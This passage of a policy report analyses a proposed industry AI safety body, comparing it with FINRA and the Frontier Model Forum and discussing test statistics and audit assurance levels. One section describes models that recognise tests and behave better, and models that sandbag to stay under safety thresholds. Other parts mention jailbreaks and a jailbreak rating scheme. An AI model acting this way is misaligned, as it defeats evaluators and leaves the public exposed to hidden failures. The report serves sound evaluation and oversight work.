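Rounding up gives 2,995 runs. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a tester who stopped after 1,000 runs would miss the failure about 37% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the tester needs about three times as many runs as there are, on average, per failure. A failure that occurs once in a million runs therefore requires about three million.

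A test can also miss rare failures. After 2,995 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but it could still be 1 in 10,000. A test of this size would miss a failure that rare about three times in four. If customers started a million runs a day, it would happen about 100 times a day.

A few thousand runs of a chatbot take little time, but an agent may work on one task for an hour, and 2,995 such runs would take 125 days one after another. The testers would need at least eight running at all times to finish in the imagined review's 16 days of testing. Developers often cap how much testers can use a model, and Brundage and colleagues call some of these limits "crushingly low". They also describe faults that appear only after hours of testing, and companies that swap in a weaker version of a model without notice when their computers are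 busy.

The formula also assumes that the runs resemble real use and don't repeat one another. Suppose the failure occurs every time on 1 kind of task in 1,000 and never on the others. A tester who picks three kinds of task at random and runs each 1,000 times has made 3,000 runs, more than the formula requires, but has only a 0.3% chance of finding the failure. Testing more kinds of task would help more than repeating the same ones. Test results also go out of date, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, because a system that passed last month may behave differently today.

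### When a model recognises the test

Test runs are even less independent when the model recognises the test. Frontier models can sometimes do this, perhaps because a company in the scenario has an implausible name or a password has been left where the model is bound to find it. Recognition does not bias the result unless it changes the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, all those runs are biased in the same direction, and adding more runs of the same kind does not remove the bias.

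Recognising tests can greatly increase the number of runs that testers need. Suppose a model has the same failure rate of 1 in 1,000 but never misbehaves in a run that it recognises as a test. If it recognises half of the test runs, the observable failure rate drops to 1 in 2,000, and testers need 5,990 runs. If it recognises nine in ten, they need 29,956. If it recognises all of them, no number of runs will reveal the failure.

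Tests for dangerous abilities face a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could, for example to stay under a safety threshold. Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) list sandbagging among the behaviours that can undermine a test, and they expect the risk to grow as models become more capable. They propose looking inside the model for signs that don't appear in its output, which requires more than black-box access. Testers can also make their scenarios more like real work. A company can watch for the failure after release, when there are fewer signs to the model that it is being tested, but by then the public is already exposed to the problem.

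### What a full audit would add

Because testing a model has these limits, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. Some of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, and so stand to gain from demand for them. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusion. It describes its cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

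| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model; some company documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; safety records; staff in several departments | Secret models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
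| AAL-3, high | Several years | All internals; any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which would surely include SAFA's founders. They expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

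A 30-day review would reach AAL-1 at best. At that level, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. They could soundly conclude only that, in a few weeks and with the access they had, they found no evidence that this system could do a particular dangerous thing. To reach AAL-2, SAFA would need auditors who stayed for months and saw the company's records, whether or not the company had a release planned.

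An audit of the company could catch risks that a perfect test of one model would miss. The company may use a more powerful model internally, with fewer safeguards, and never submit it for review. It may connect the approved model to new tools a week after release. It may also protect its public product well but leave the model's files easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards that the testers approved.

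Practice in January 2026 fell short of this. Most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer gets, and the few with more usually worked under confidential contracts. They examined a model once, seldom looked at how the company made decisions, and depended on its goodwill for access to the next model. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without naming the assessors. Brundage and colleagues thought one of the first audits to reach even AAL-1 was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

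Even with more auditors and better access, audits would still need detailed criteria. Brundage and colleagues found no widely accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough. SAFA could supply them by turning voluntary promises into defined practice, as it plans to do. Brundage and colleagues would also have a separate non-profit inspect auditors and withdraw the credentials of bad ones, and the government would have final approval of the non-profit's standards. As reported, SAFA would set auditors' qualifications without government approval.

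## How does FINRA work, and how much of its model would SAFA copy?

FINRA, the reported model for SAFA, is a non-profit company whose members are brokerage firms, which buy and sell shares, bonds and other securities for customers and for themselves. Federal law requires nearly all US brokerage firms to join, and the SEC reviews FINRA's rules and punishments.

### From voluntary to compulsory membership

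FINRA's powers go back to the Maloney Act of 1938, an amendment to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Stock exchanges already policed their own members, but many brokers traded off the exchanges, and the young SEC could not watch them all. The Act let those brokers form associations that would register with the SEC, write rules of conduct and discipline members who broke them. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. In 2007 it took over regulating the New York Stock Exchange's member firms and changed its name to FINRA.

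For more than forty years no law required a firm to join. But the Act let the association bar its members from giving non-members the discounts they gave one another. A firm that stayed out had to deal on the same terms as the general public, which was expensive. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for firms that deal with the public.

### Rules, inspections and money

FINRA drafts a new rule and invites comments from member firms, investors and others. It then files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it for another round of comment. The SEC must approve all rules, with limited exceptions, according to FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026). Even a change in fees must be filed. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) says that the SEC also inspects FINRA and oversees its budget, governance and pay. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies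 for Congress, checks how well the SEC oversees FINRA.

FINRA examines some firms routinely, choosing them by risk, and investigates others because of a complaint or another warning sign. It conducted 970 routine examinations in 2025, about three for every ten member firms, so an average firm might expect one about every three years. Between examinations, FINRA's computers search an average of 884.9 billion market events a day for signs of manipulation, whereas a pre-release review examines an AI model once.

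When examiners find a breach, FINRA can settle the matter informally or bring a disciplinary case. A hearing panel, which may include people from member firms, decides the case. The accused can appeal to FINRA's own appeal body, the National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. Penalties include fines, restitution (repayment to customers who lost money) and suspension. In the worst cases, FINRA can bar a person from the industry or expel a firm.

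Member firms pay for most of this through fees that depend on their revenue, their trading volume and the number of people they register. FINRA leaves fines out of its operating budget, so it doesn't need to punish anyone to pay its staff. It also has $2.3 billion in reserves, originally from selling its interests in the Nasdaq stock exchange. Because thousands of firms pay by formula and the reserves would cover more than a year's spending, FINRA can anger any one member and still keep operating.

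FINRA says its board has 22 seats: 11 for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive. The public governors, who hold half the seats, may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm or a self-regulatory organisation. The current chair, Scott Curtis of Raymond James Financial, is an industry governor. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and the board appoints the remaining governors, including all the public ones, from candidates proposed by its own nominating committee.

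Some of the public governors have worked in the industry or regulated it, including a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, and two former directors of the SEC division responsible for trading and markets. They understand what they are supervising, but they may also see it much as the firms do.

In the latest official figures on FINRA's size, the counts of firms and representatives come from its 2026 industry snapshot, and the rest come from its annual report and budget.

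| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Member firms, 2025 | 3,184 |
| Registered representatives, 2025 | 639,723 |
| Employees, end of 2025 | About 3,700 |
| Budgeted operating expenses, 2026 | $1,224 million |
| Fines, 2025 | $77.6 million |
| Restitution ordered, 2025 | $17.1 million |
| Individuals barred, 2025 | 187 |
| Firms expelled, 2025 | 1 |

The fines figure includes $3.4 million in disgorgement, profit from wrongdoing that an offender has to give up. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* excludes disgorgement and lists $74.2 million in fines.

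### A case from inspection to appeal

Eric Smith founded Consulting Services Support Corporation in 1998, owned most of it and ran it. One of its subsidiaries was a brokerage firm and a FINRA member, but Smith never registered with FINRA. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that between 2010 and 2015 Smith became more and more involved in the brokerage firm's work, and that he directed its representatives to sell bonds using offering documents he had prepared. The last of these documents contained false or misleading statements about the parent company's finances and prospects, and four investors put in $130,000.

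FINRA discovered this through a routine examination and complaints from investors. It charged Smith with breaking several securities laws and rules, including the main federal provision against securities fraud. It ordered him to pay back the $130,000 and barred him from associating with any member firm. The SEC upheld the decision, and Smith took the case to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which ruled against him on 16 June 2026.

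In court, Smith did not dispute the findings but argued that a private body should not be able to discipline someone who had never joined it. The judges replied that the statute also covers "persons associated with" members, and that Smith was one because he controlled a member firm.

Smith had never agreed to FINRA's authority, so its power over him came from Congress. A private club that relied only on contracts could have expelled his brokerage firm, but Smith could then have sold his next bonds through another firm. FINRA's bar covered every member firm, and because membership is compulsory, that shut him out of nearly every firm in the country that sells securities to the public.

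Smith also claimed a right to a jury trial under *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks fines for fraud. The Sixth Circuit refused to decide the point because Smith had not raised it before the SEC. The majority added that he "may well have been entitled" to one, and another judge objected to the court commenting on a question it could not decide. InvestmentNews advised compliance teams to raise constitutional objections early.

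### How well FINRA has done its job

FINRA's two most famous failures involved Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. In December 2008 Madoff confessed to a fraud in which customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. His brokerage firm had belonged to NASD and then FINRA for decades, and he had held senior positions at NASD. In February 2009 the SEC accused Stanford of a multibillion-dollar fraud involving certificates of deposit that were issued by his bank in Antigua and sold by a FINRA member firm.

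A special committee of FINRA's board investigated both cases that year. It found that between 2003 and 2005 at least five sources had given credible warnings that Stanford's certificates might be fraudulent. FINRA was slow to act, partly because staff doubted that the certificates were securities and therefore within its remit. Madoff ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, which was the SEC's responsibility, not FINRA's, but the committee concluded that FINRA's examiners had come across facts they should have pursued.

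The SEC did no better. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff over 16 years but never properly checked whether his trades took place, and that some of its staff had suspected Stanford since 1997. Having an overseer does not guarantee that disasters will be prevented. Both frauds also grew in areas where one regulator could assume another was responsible, and SAFA could leave similar gaps if its rules covered only models that were about to go on sale.

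Critics also accuse FINRA of being too lenient with repeat offenders. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year.

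In FINRA's defense, these records come from BrokerCheck, a free public database that FINRA runs. Without it, customers could not look up a broker's past, and the study would have been much harder to do. Many of the entries are complaints that firms settled, which doesn't prove guilt. Since 2022, FINRA has also been able to make firms with unusually bad records set money aside. But bad brokers are fairly easy to identify from the database, which makes it harder to explain why so many stay in business.

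FINRA's recent figures are ambiguous. It filed 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, a drop of about 23%, according to an analysis on the law firm CSG Law's website, quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*. The number of fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to 10, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. Official figures show that restitution fell from $24.0 million to $17.1 million. FINRA's staff also shrank that year, from about 4,200 to about 3,700.

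This could mean that FINRA has grown more lenient, but its *Key Statistics* warns that the number of formal actions leaves out investigations resolved informally, and FINRA has been expanding a programme for fixing problems that way. It barred slightly more people in 2025 than in 2024 (187 against 182), so it has not become more lenient with everyone. Expulsions are rare in any year. FINRA expelled 19 firms from 2020 to 2024 and one in 2025.

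People also disagree about whom FINRA punishes. A FINRA spokesperson denied that formal actions against small firms had risen by 90% between 2020 and 2025, but accepted that there had been "a far more modest increase". About nine in ten member firms are small, so we would expect them to account for most cases even if FINRA treated all firms alike.

### The Alpine case

Smith's argument about private power came up earlier in the case of Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm that FINRA accused of charging customers unreasonable fees. After FINRA ordered the firm to stop certain practices, Alpine sued in October 2022, claiming that FINRA's structure was unconstitutional. FINRA then concluded that Alpine had disobeyed the order and began fast-track proceedings to expel it, according to the appeals court's opinion, as reproduced by Hall Approved.

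Alpine's lawyers argued that FINRA is unconstitutional whether it is private or part of the government. If it is private, they said, it violates the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars the government from handing its powers to a private body without keeping control. If it is part of the government, it violates the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, which sets out how the government must appoint its officers.

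In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave Alpine a narrow victory by ruling that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision. Federal law turns FINRA's membership decision into "a flat legal prohibition on trading securities at all", according to the ruling as quoted in the National Law Review. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because an expelled firm has to close its securities business at once, and a later victory at the SEC could not undo the damage. The court did not decide whether FINRA as a whole is constitutional.

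Judge Justin Walker would have gone further and stopped the entire proceeding. According to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024), he wrote that FINRA "wields significant executive authority" when it investigates, prosecutes and judges a company that must by law submit to it. In his view, only the President and officers who answer to him may use such power. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* finds this ironic, because earlier in the same case Walker had described the government as controlling FINRA's work from start to finish. The law firm read the ruling as "business as usual" for FINRA in nearly all respects.

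Alpine asked the Supreme Court to step in. FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) replied that Alpine already had the relief it needed, and presented FINRA as part of a "centuries-old tradition of securities self-regulation". The case went back to the district court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on 23 April 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight counts and held that FINRA is a private entity, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. The eighth count claimed a right to a jury trial. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported that Howell found her court had no jurisdiction over that count because Alpine would have to take it directly to an appeals court.

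Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, and a news search in early December 2026 found no later ruling. FINRA keeps almost all its powers for now, but the question of jury trials is unsettled in the regions covered by two appeals courts and could reach the Supreme Court.

SEC oversight is largely what has protected FINRA so far. The 2024 ruling went against FINRA only where it could act before the SEC had reviewed the case. *Between Contract and Command*, an article in the Wayne Law Review, would extend that logic. It accepts FINRA's authority over firms that chose to apply for membership, but argues that the SEC or a court should decide the most serious cases from scratch. Courts also expect the SEC to take its oversight role seriously. Mealey's *D.C. Panel Says SEC Must Better Explain Denial Of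 FINRA Rulemaking Petition* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, a D.C. Circuit panel found that the SEC had given only a "boilerplate" reason for refusing a brokerage firm's request to abolish FINRA's arbitration rules, and told the agency to explain its refusal properly.

### FINRA, the July proposal and SAFA side by side

SAFA has no equivalent, or none that anyone has reported, for most of the features that give FINRA its power. The middle column comes from Hassabis's essay, and the last from the accounts by Stan and 李.

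| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Securities Exchange Act, as amended by the Maloney Act | None specified; would need legal force for its compulsory stage | None reported |
| Compulsory? | Yes, for firms that deal with the public | Voluntary at first; later, frontier models must pass to enter the US market | Voluntary; terms of membership undecided |
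| Overseer | SEC | Federal government; agency not named | None |
| Sanctions | Fines, restitution, suspension, bars, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market, in the compulsory stage | Unknown |
| Funding | Mostly fees from members and users | Mostly industry | Unknown |
| Appeal | Within FINRA, then the SEC, then a federal court | Not described | Unknown |

SAFA could still copy much of FINRA's model. It could charge member companies fees set by a formula, give public members half the seats on its board and publish its disciplinary decisions. FINRA's qualifying examinations for brokers are a reasonable model for testing auditors, although brokers work in the industry FINRA regulates and the auditors would be outsiders checking the AI industry. Member companies could even sign contracts, enforceable in court, that let SAFA inspect and fine them.

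Contracts bind only those who sign them, though, and probably only while they remain members. A brokerage firm that leaves FINRA has to stop dealing with the public, but a lab that left SAFA could go on selling its models. Expulsion is FINRA's heaviest penalty because it closes the firm, whereas a lab expelled from SAFA would lose some reputation but no longer have to follow the rules. FINRA can also easily manage without one of its 3,184 firms, while SAFA would lose a third of its founders if one of them left.

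NASD managed without compulsory membership for decades, so SAFA could also start as a voluntary body and acquire legal force later. But NASD was registered with the SEC from the start, and an Act of Congress permitted the rule on discounts that made membership so valuable. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed among themselves to give outsiders worse terms, they would risk breaking antitrust law. FINRA has some protection from that law because the SEC supervises it.

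The Long-Term Stock Exchange is already using the SEC route for AI. *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, a press release carried by Traders Magazine on 1 December 2026, describes proposals that would require companies to have their AI risk policies and safeguards independently examined every year and to report on them publicly. Like FINRA, a stock exchange is a self-regulatory organisation under the SEC. Its listing standards have a serious limit, since they apply only to companies that list on it, but the SEC can review them and the public can comment before they take effect. No such review or comment period is known for SAFA's standards.

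Operating without the government would protect SAFA from the kind of legal challenge Alpine has brought against FINRA, because Congress would have given SAFA no power. The compulsory stage in Hassabis's plan would be more open to such a challenge. Barring a model from the US market would be a legal prohibition much like the one in the Alpine case, and under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a federal agency would probably need the chance to review the decision before it took effect.

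Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, sees the same difficulty. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts that there is a serious case for giving regulatory power to private experts, because the government has less expertise than the labs and moves too slowly. But he calls that case incomplete, because this kind of self-regulation has failed repeatedly and its advocates may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

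SAFA would therefore resemble FINRA in its outward form, as a private body with rules written by the industry. In July the Claims Journal story explained FINRA's authority by saying that the SEC "essentially farms out oversight" to it. On the present plan, nobody would delegate oversight to SAFA. 李 describes SAFA as closer to an industry standards organisation than to a regulator, which is more accurate than the comparison with FINRA.

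### Five questions from July

Nine days after Hassabis published his essay, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which lists the problems that a FINRA for AI would have to solve. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, wrote it with Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the US standards agency NIST, and Kat Duffy, who directs an AI programme at the Council. The article assumes that the body would report to the SEC, and some of the questions it raises become harder without an overseer.

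Independence is the clearest example. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compared an industry-funded body to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They noted that FINRA gives public governors the larger share of seats, but that people still worry about "composition drift", in which those governors' own interests gradually pull the board away from public priorities. The SEC can at least inspect the FINRA board's work and question its budget, whereas nobody outside SAFA would have that job. The three also wanted AI companies to pay only for shared testing tools, and wanted no industry money to fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested", which the industry itself would write under SAFA.

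Access to models now depends on each lab's goodwill, whereas FINRA's members cannot turn its examiners away and stay in business. SAFA could write a right of access into its membership contract, which would be a real improvement, but a lab that disliked the terms could refuse to join. SAFA would also need to find people skilled enough to run the tests, but its lack of an overseer should make little difference to that. A private body may even find it easier than a government agency to match the labs' salaries.

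National security is also a harder problem for a body that tests AI than for FINRA. No FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was a security secret, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, but tests of frontier models soon would. Early access to every lab's models would also make the tester one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. SAFA could ask federal agencies to help with the sensitive tests, as Hassabis proposed, but without a formal link to the government it would have no settled way to handle classified results. It would be at less risk of the opposite failure that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy described, becoming an arm of the intelligence services without the safeguards that apply to them.

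The absence of a government overseer could help or hurt SAFA's legitimacy. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expected allies in Europe and Asia to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body judge international standards, and expected the public to distrust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Frazier suggests that other countries might accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run solely by the US government. But SAFA would not be independent of the three companies it was judging, and foreign governments might well care more about its ties to the companies than about its independence from Washington.

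An overseer would make little difference to the remaining question, measurement. Besides saturated benchmarks and outdated certificates, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point to test results reported without any statement of uncertainty. The SEC has no special knowledge of these problems and could not supply the missing science, though it could make a body it supervised publish its methods and answer objections before a standard took effect.

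## How does SAFA differ from the Frontier Model Forum?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they launched with Microsoft in July 2023. The Forum writes guidance, funds research and lets its members warn one another of dangers. SAFA would set rules and decide which outsiders are qualified to check whether companies follow them. How much the two would differ in practice depends on points that SAFA's planners had not settled in September, especially whether SAFA would test models itself.

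### Who belongs to the Forum and who pays for it

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, when it could still describe itself as "the only industry-supported body" working on the safety of frontier models. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), which the Forum's executive director presented as testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June, gives the most recent full list of members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In August the Forum's home page named only the four founders, but this is probably old text, since no source reports that Amazon or Meta has left.

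To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Membership* page also requires applicants to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of their models, and to have an internal review process that can delay or suspend a release. They must support outside research and promise at least three years of funding.

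The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. The threshold moves as models improve, much like the one Brundage and colleagues propose. The Forum chose a broad definition to bring in more companies with something to contribute. Companies would have more reason to argue about SAFA's definition, since it would determine whose models need evaluation.

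The Forum is a non-profit business association with a policy against lobbying. Its founders planned an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. But the current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and an operating board of representatives from member companies. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company, and at least four of them held jobs in policy or external affairs.

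Members' fees fund the Forum, which had operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The annual report doesn't give the number of employees, but that budget could hardly support more than a couple of dozen. If the companies contributed equally, each one's share of the 2025 revenue would be $500,000. The entire $3 million would pay for between five and ten audits at the lowest level of assurance defined by Brundage and colleagues, based on their cost estimates.

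### What the Forum has produced

Much of the Forum's output is guidance on frontier AI frameworks, which explain how a company will manage the most severe risks from its models. Four technical reports cover how to test for dangerous capabilities, classify risks and set thresholds, choose safeguards, and arrange outside assessments. Shorter briefs deal with particular dangers. One from March 2025 sorts the results of biological safety tests into those a company should publish, show only to trusted experts, or keep private.

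Some of this work is moving into a formal standard. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), an accredited US standards developer, is drafting a framework for managing risks unique to frontier AI, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Meserole has publicly supported the project. SAFA could adopt the finished standard or write its own, which might leave companies with two standards to follow.

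The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which its four founders and several philanthropic donors set up in October 2023. The Forum took over the fund in 2025, after the previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was closing. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second gave just over $5.2 million to 11, chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund began with about $12 million, so it has less than $3 million left, which the Forum intends to spend on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

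One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can help someone fix problems in virus experiments. It has 322 questions, some with photographs and microscope images. Another grant paid for about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. Independent testers could use both, whether or not SAFA opens.

The Forum's most unusual achievement is an agreement, signed by all its members in March 2025, to exchange confidential information. The agreement covers weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards), attempts to steal or tamper with models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported that by February 2026 members had used the agreement to share security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved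 safety methods, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much this has achieved. The progress update doesn't say how many warnings there were or give an example of an attack that one of them prevented. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't see whether or how anyone enforces it. Meserole calls the agreement voluntary.

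By late November 2026 the Forum had also released a method for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes its four scores: how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A company that learns of several jailbreaks can use the ratings to decide which to fix first. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

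### What the Forum cannot do

The Forum's published terms give it no power to make members follow its guidance. The conditions for joining put some pressure on companies, since an applicant without a safety review process should be rejected. But the terms describe no later inspection and no penalty for a member that stops meeting the conditions. Each company also decides through its own process whether to delay or suspend a release, and the Forum could not order it to do so.

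The Frontier Model Forum also does not certify auditors. Its report on outside assessments can help a company choose an assessor and plan the assessment, but assessors do not need the Forum's approval.

The Forum also publishes no verdicts on named models. The new ratings apply to jailbreaks, so they could show that one technique is more dangerous than another without showing which company's model is safest. The Virology Capabilities Test scores individual models, but the Forum has no mandate to run it on its members' models and publish the results.

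These limits come from the job the members gave the Forum. The members could give it more powers, but a board of their own representatives would then have to judge one of their companies.

The two bodies would also handle a safety failure differently. Frontier Model Forum slides on NIST's website distinguish information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company typically notifies an authority within a set time after something goes wrong. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes information sharing as voluntary, and it does not depend on an incident. A developer might use it to brief officials informally about a new threat before any harm occurs.

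Suppose a Forum member finds a prompt that makes its model write working attack code. Under the Forum's agreement, it can tell the other five companies in confidence so they can check their own models for the same weakness. If it stays silent, the Forum may never find out. SAFA's rules could require a company that had agreed to them to report the problem by a deadline, and an auditor could later check that it had done so.

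### The two bodies compared

The SAFA column below draws on the accounts by Stan and 李, and the Forum column on the Forum's own documents.

| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Develop good practice, support research and share information about severe risks | Set common safety rules for companies that develop frontier models |
| Membership | Six companies that develop or deploy frontier models | Three companies are planning it; terms of membership undecided |
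| Output | Guidance, research grants and confidential warnings | Rules for testing and incident reports; qualifications for auditors |
| Testing role | Describes methods and manages a fund that pays for new tests | Would support outside testing; might also test models itself |
| Sanctions | None in its published terms | Not set out |

The three companies planning SAFA make up half of the Forum's members and were three of its four founders. They already meet there and have legal arrangements for exchanging sensitive information. This overlap makes it harder to see SAFA as an outside check on the Forum's companies. It also raises the question of why the three didn't expand the Forum instead.

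No published account explains why the three companies planned SAFA instead of using the Forum, but the Forum's other three members may be part of the reason. Rules that bind every member would presumably need wide support within the Forum, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had objected in August to the administration's planned regulator. Three companies that broadly agree can draft rules faster if they don't need the other members' support.

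That explanation fits Microsoft less well, because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's proposal in July. Microsoft and Amazon may be waiting to see the terms, or the planners may intend to invite them later. Their absence from the reports doesn't show that either company refused to take part. But it does leave a gap, because both qualify for the Forum even if they mainly deploy other companies' models, while SAFA's rules are reportedly meant for developers. A rule on pre-release testing would need to specify who is responsible when one company builds a model and another offers it to customers.

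### Is a new body worth creating?

The main argument for SAFA is that it would provide what the Forum lacks. 李 describes the planned body as having more executive power than the Forum and says it could take part directly in testing and evaluation. Common rules with outside checks would let customers and rivals find out whether a company has done enough, which guidance leaves each company to decide for itself.

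Separating the two jobs could also protect the Forum's information sharing. A company may be willing to describe an embarrassing weakness to people who will use the warning only to fix their own models, but it would be more careful if the Forum could also treat the weakness as a breach of the rules. Aviation and medicine both keep confidential reporting schemes separate from the bodies that discipline people, for much the same reason.

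However, a new organisation would have to build from nothing what the Forum took years to develop. The Forum needed twenty months from its launch to get its information-sharing agreement signed, including about a year working with members' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections. That agreement was voluntary and narrow, whereas rules on testing, incidents and auditors would cover more ground and cost companies more to follow. Having only three founders and the greater alarm about AI in 2026 should help, but an organisation launched within a few months could easily open before it has any usable rules.

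Meserole similarly told Congress in June that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than "standing up new institutions from scratch". His testimony predates the reports about SAFA and concerns channels for sharing information with the government, so it can't be taken as the Forum's opinion of SAFA. The reasoning also applies to SAFA's incident reports, some of which would cover the same weaknesses and threats, but it applies less well to auditor qualifications because the Forum has no qualification scheme to build on.

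An unnamed person who had taken part in work related to the Forum was more sceptical. According to 李, citing The Information, this person thought that creating such an organisation might not really solve the problems of AI governance, and that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies in response to public worry about risk. This is one person's opinion, paraphrased and translated, and it gives no evidence about the motives of SAFA's planners. But the person has worked with the Forum, and so has seen how much an industry body can do when its members make all the decisions themselves.

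The remark would apply most to a SAFA that opened without testing models and could not penalise companies. Its rules on testing and incidents would be advice, which the Forum can already give, and only the auditor qualifications would clearly be new. Those could still be useful, especially if companies had to hire a qualified auditor and let it publish its conclusions. If SAFA tested models and could impose real penalties, it would be doing work that the Forum cannot do under its present terms.

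### What the Forum has said about SAFA

A non-exhaustive search found no public statement by the Forum about SAFA. The Information tagged its September article with the Forum's name, which is consistent with the comparison that 李 relays but does not mean that the Forum commented.

There are no known reports of a merger, a transfer of work or an agreed division of labour between SAFA and the Forum. The Forum's February plans would allow a division of labour, since they included developing ways for its information sharing to work alongside other channels as they emerged, including channels for incident reporting. The Forum could keep handling confidential warnings while SAFA wrote the rules for formal reports, but this is only a possibility, and the Forum published its plans seven months before SAFA's name appeared in the press.

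The Forum shows no sign of winding down. Representatives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic praised its jailbreak ratings in the November release, as did those of Amazon and Microsoft. The release doesn't quote Meta, but that alone is not enough to suggest that Meta has left. The Forum is taking public comments on the ratings until 21 December and plans to update them afterwards, around the time SAFA's planners hoped to open it.

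## What would OpenAI and Anthropic learn by testing each other's models?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum warn one another of dangers but do not share unreleased models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on models the other was already selling. In 2026 they came close to signing a contract to do it again.

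### The deal that lapsed in 2026

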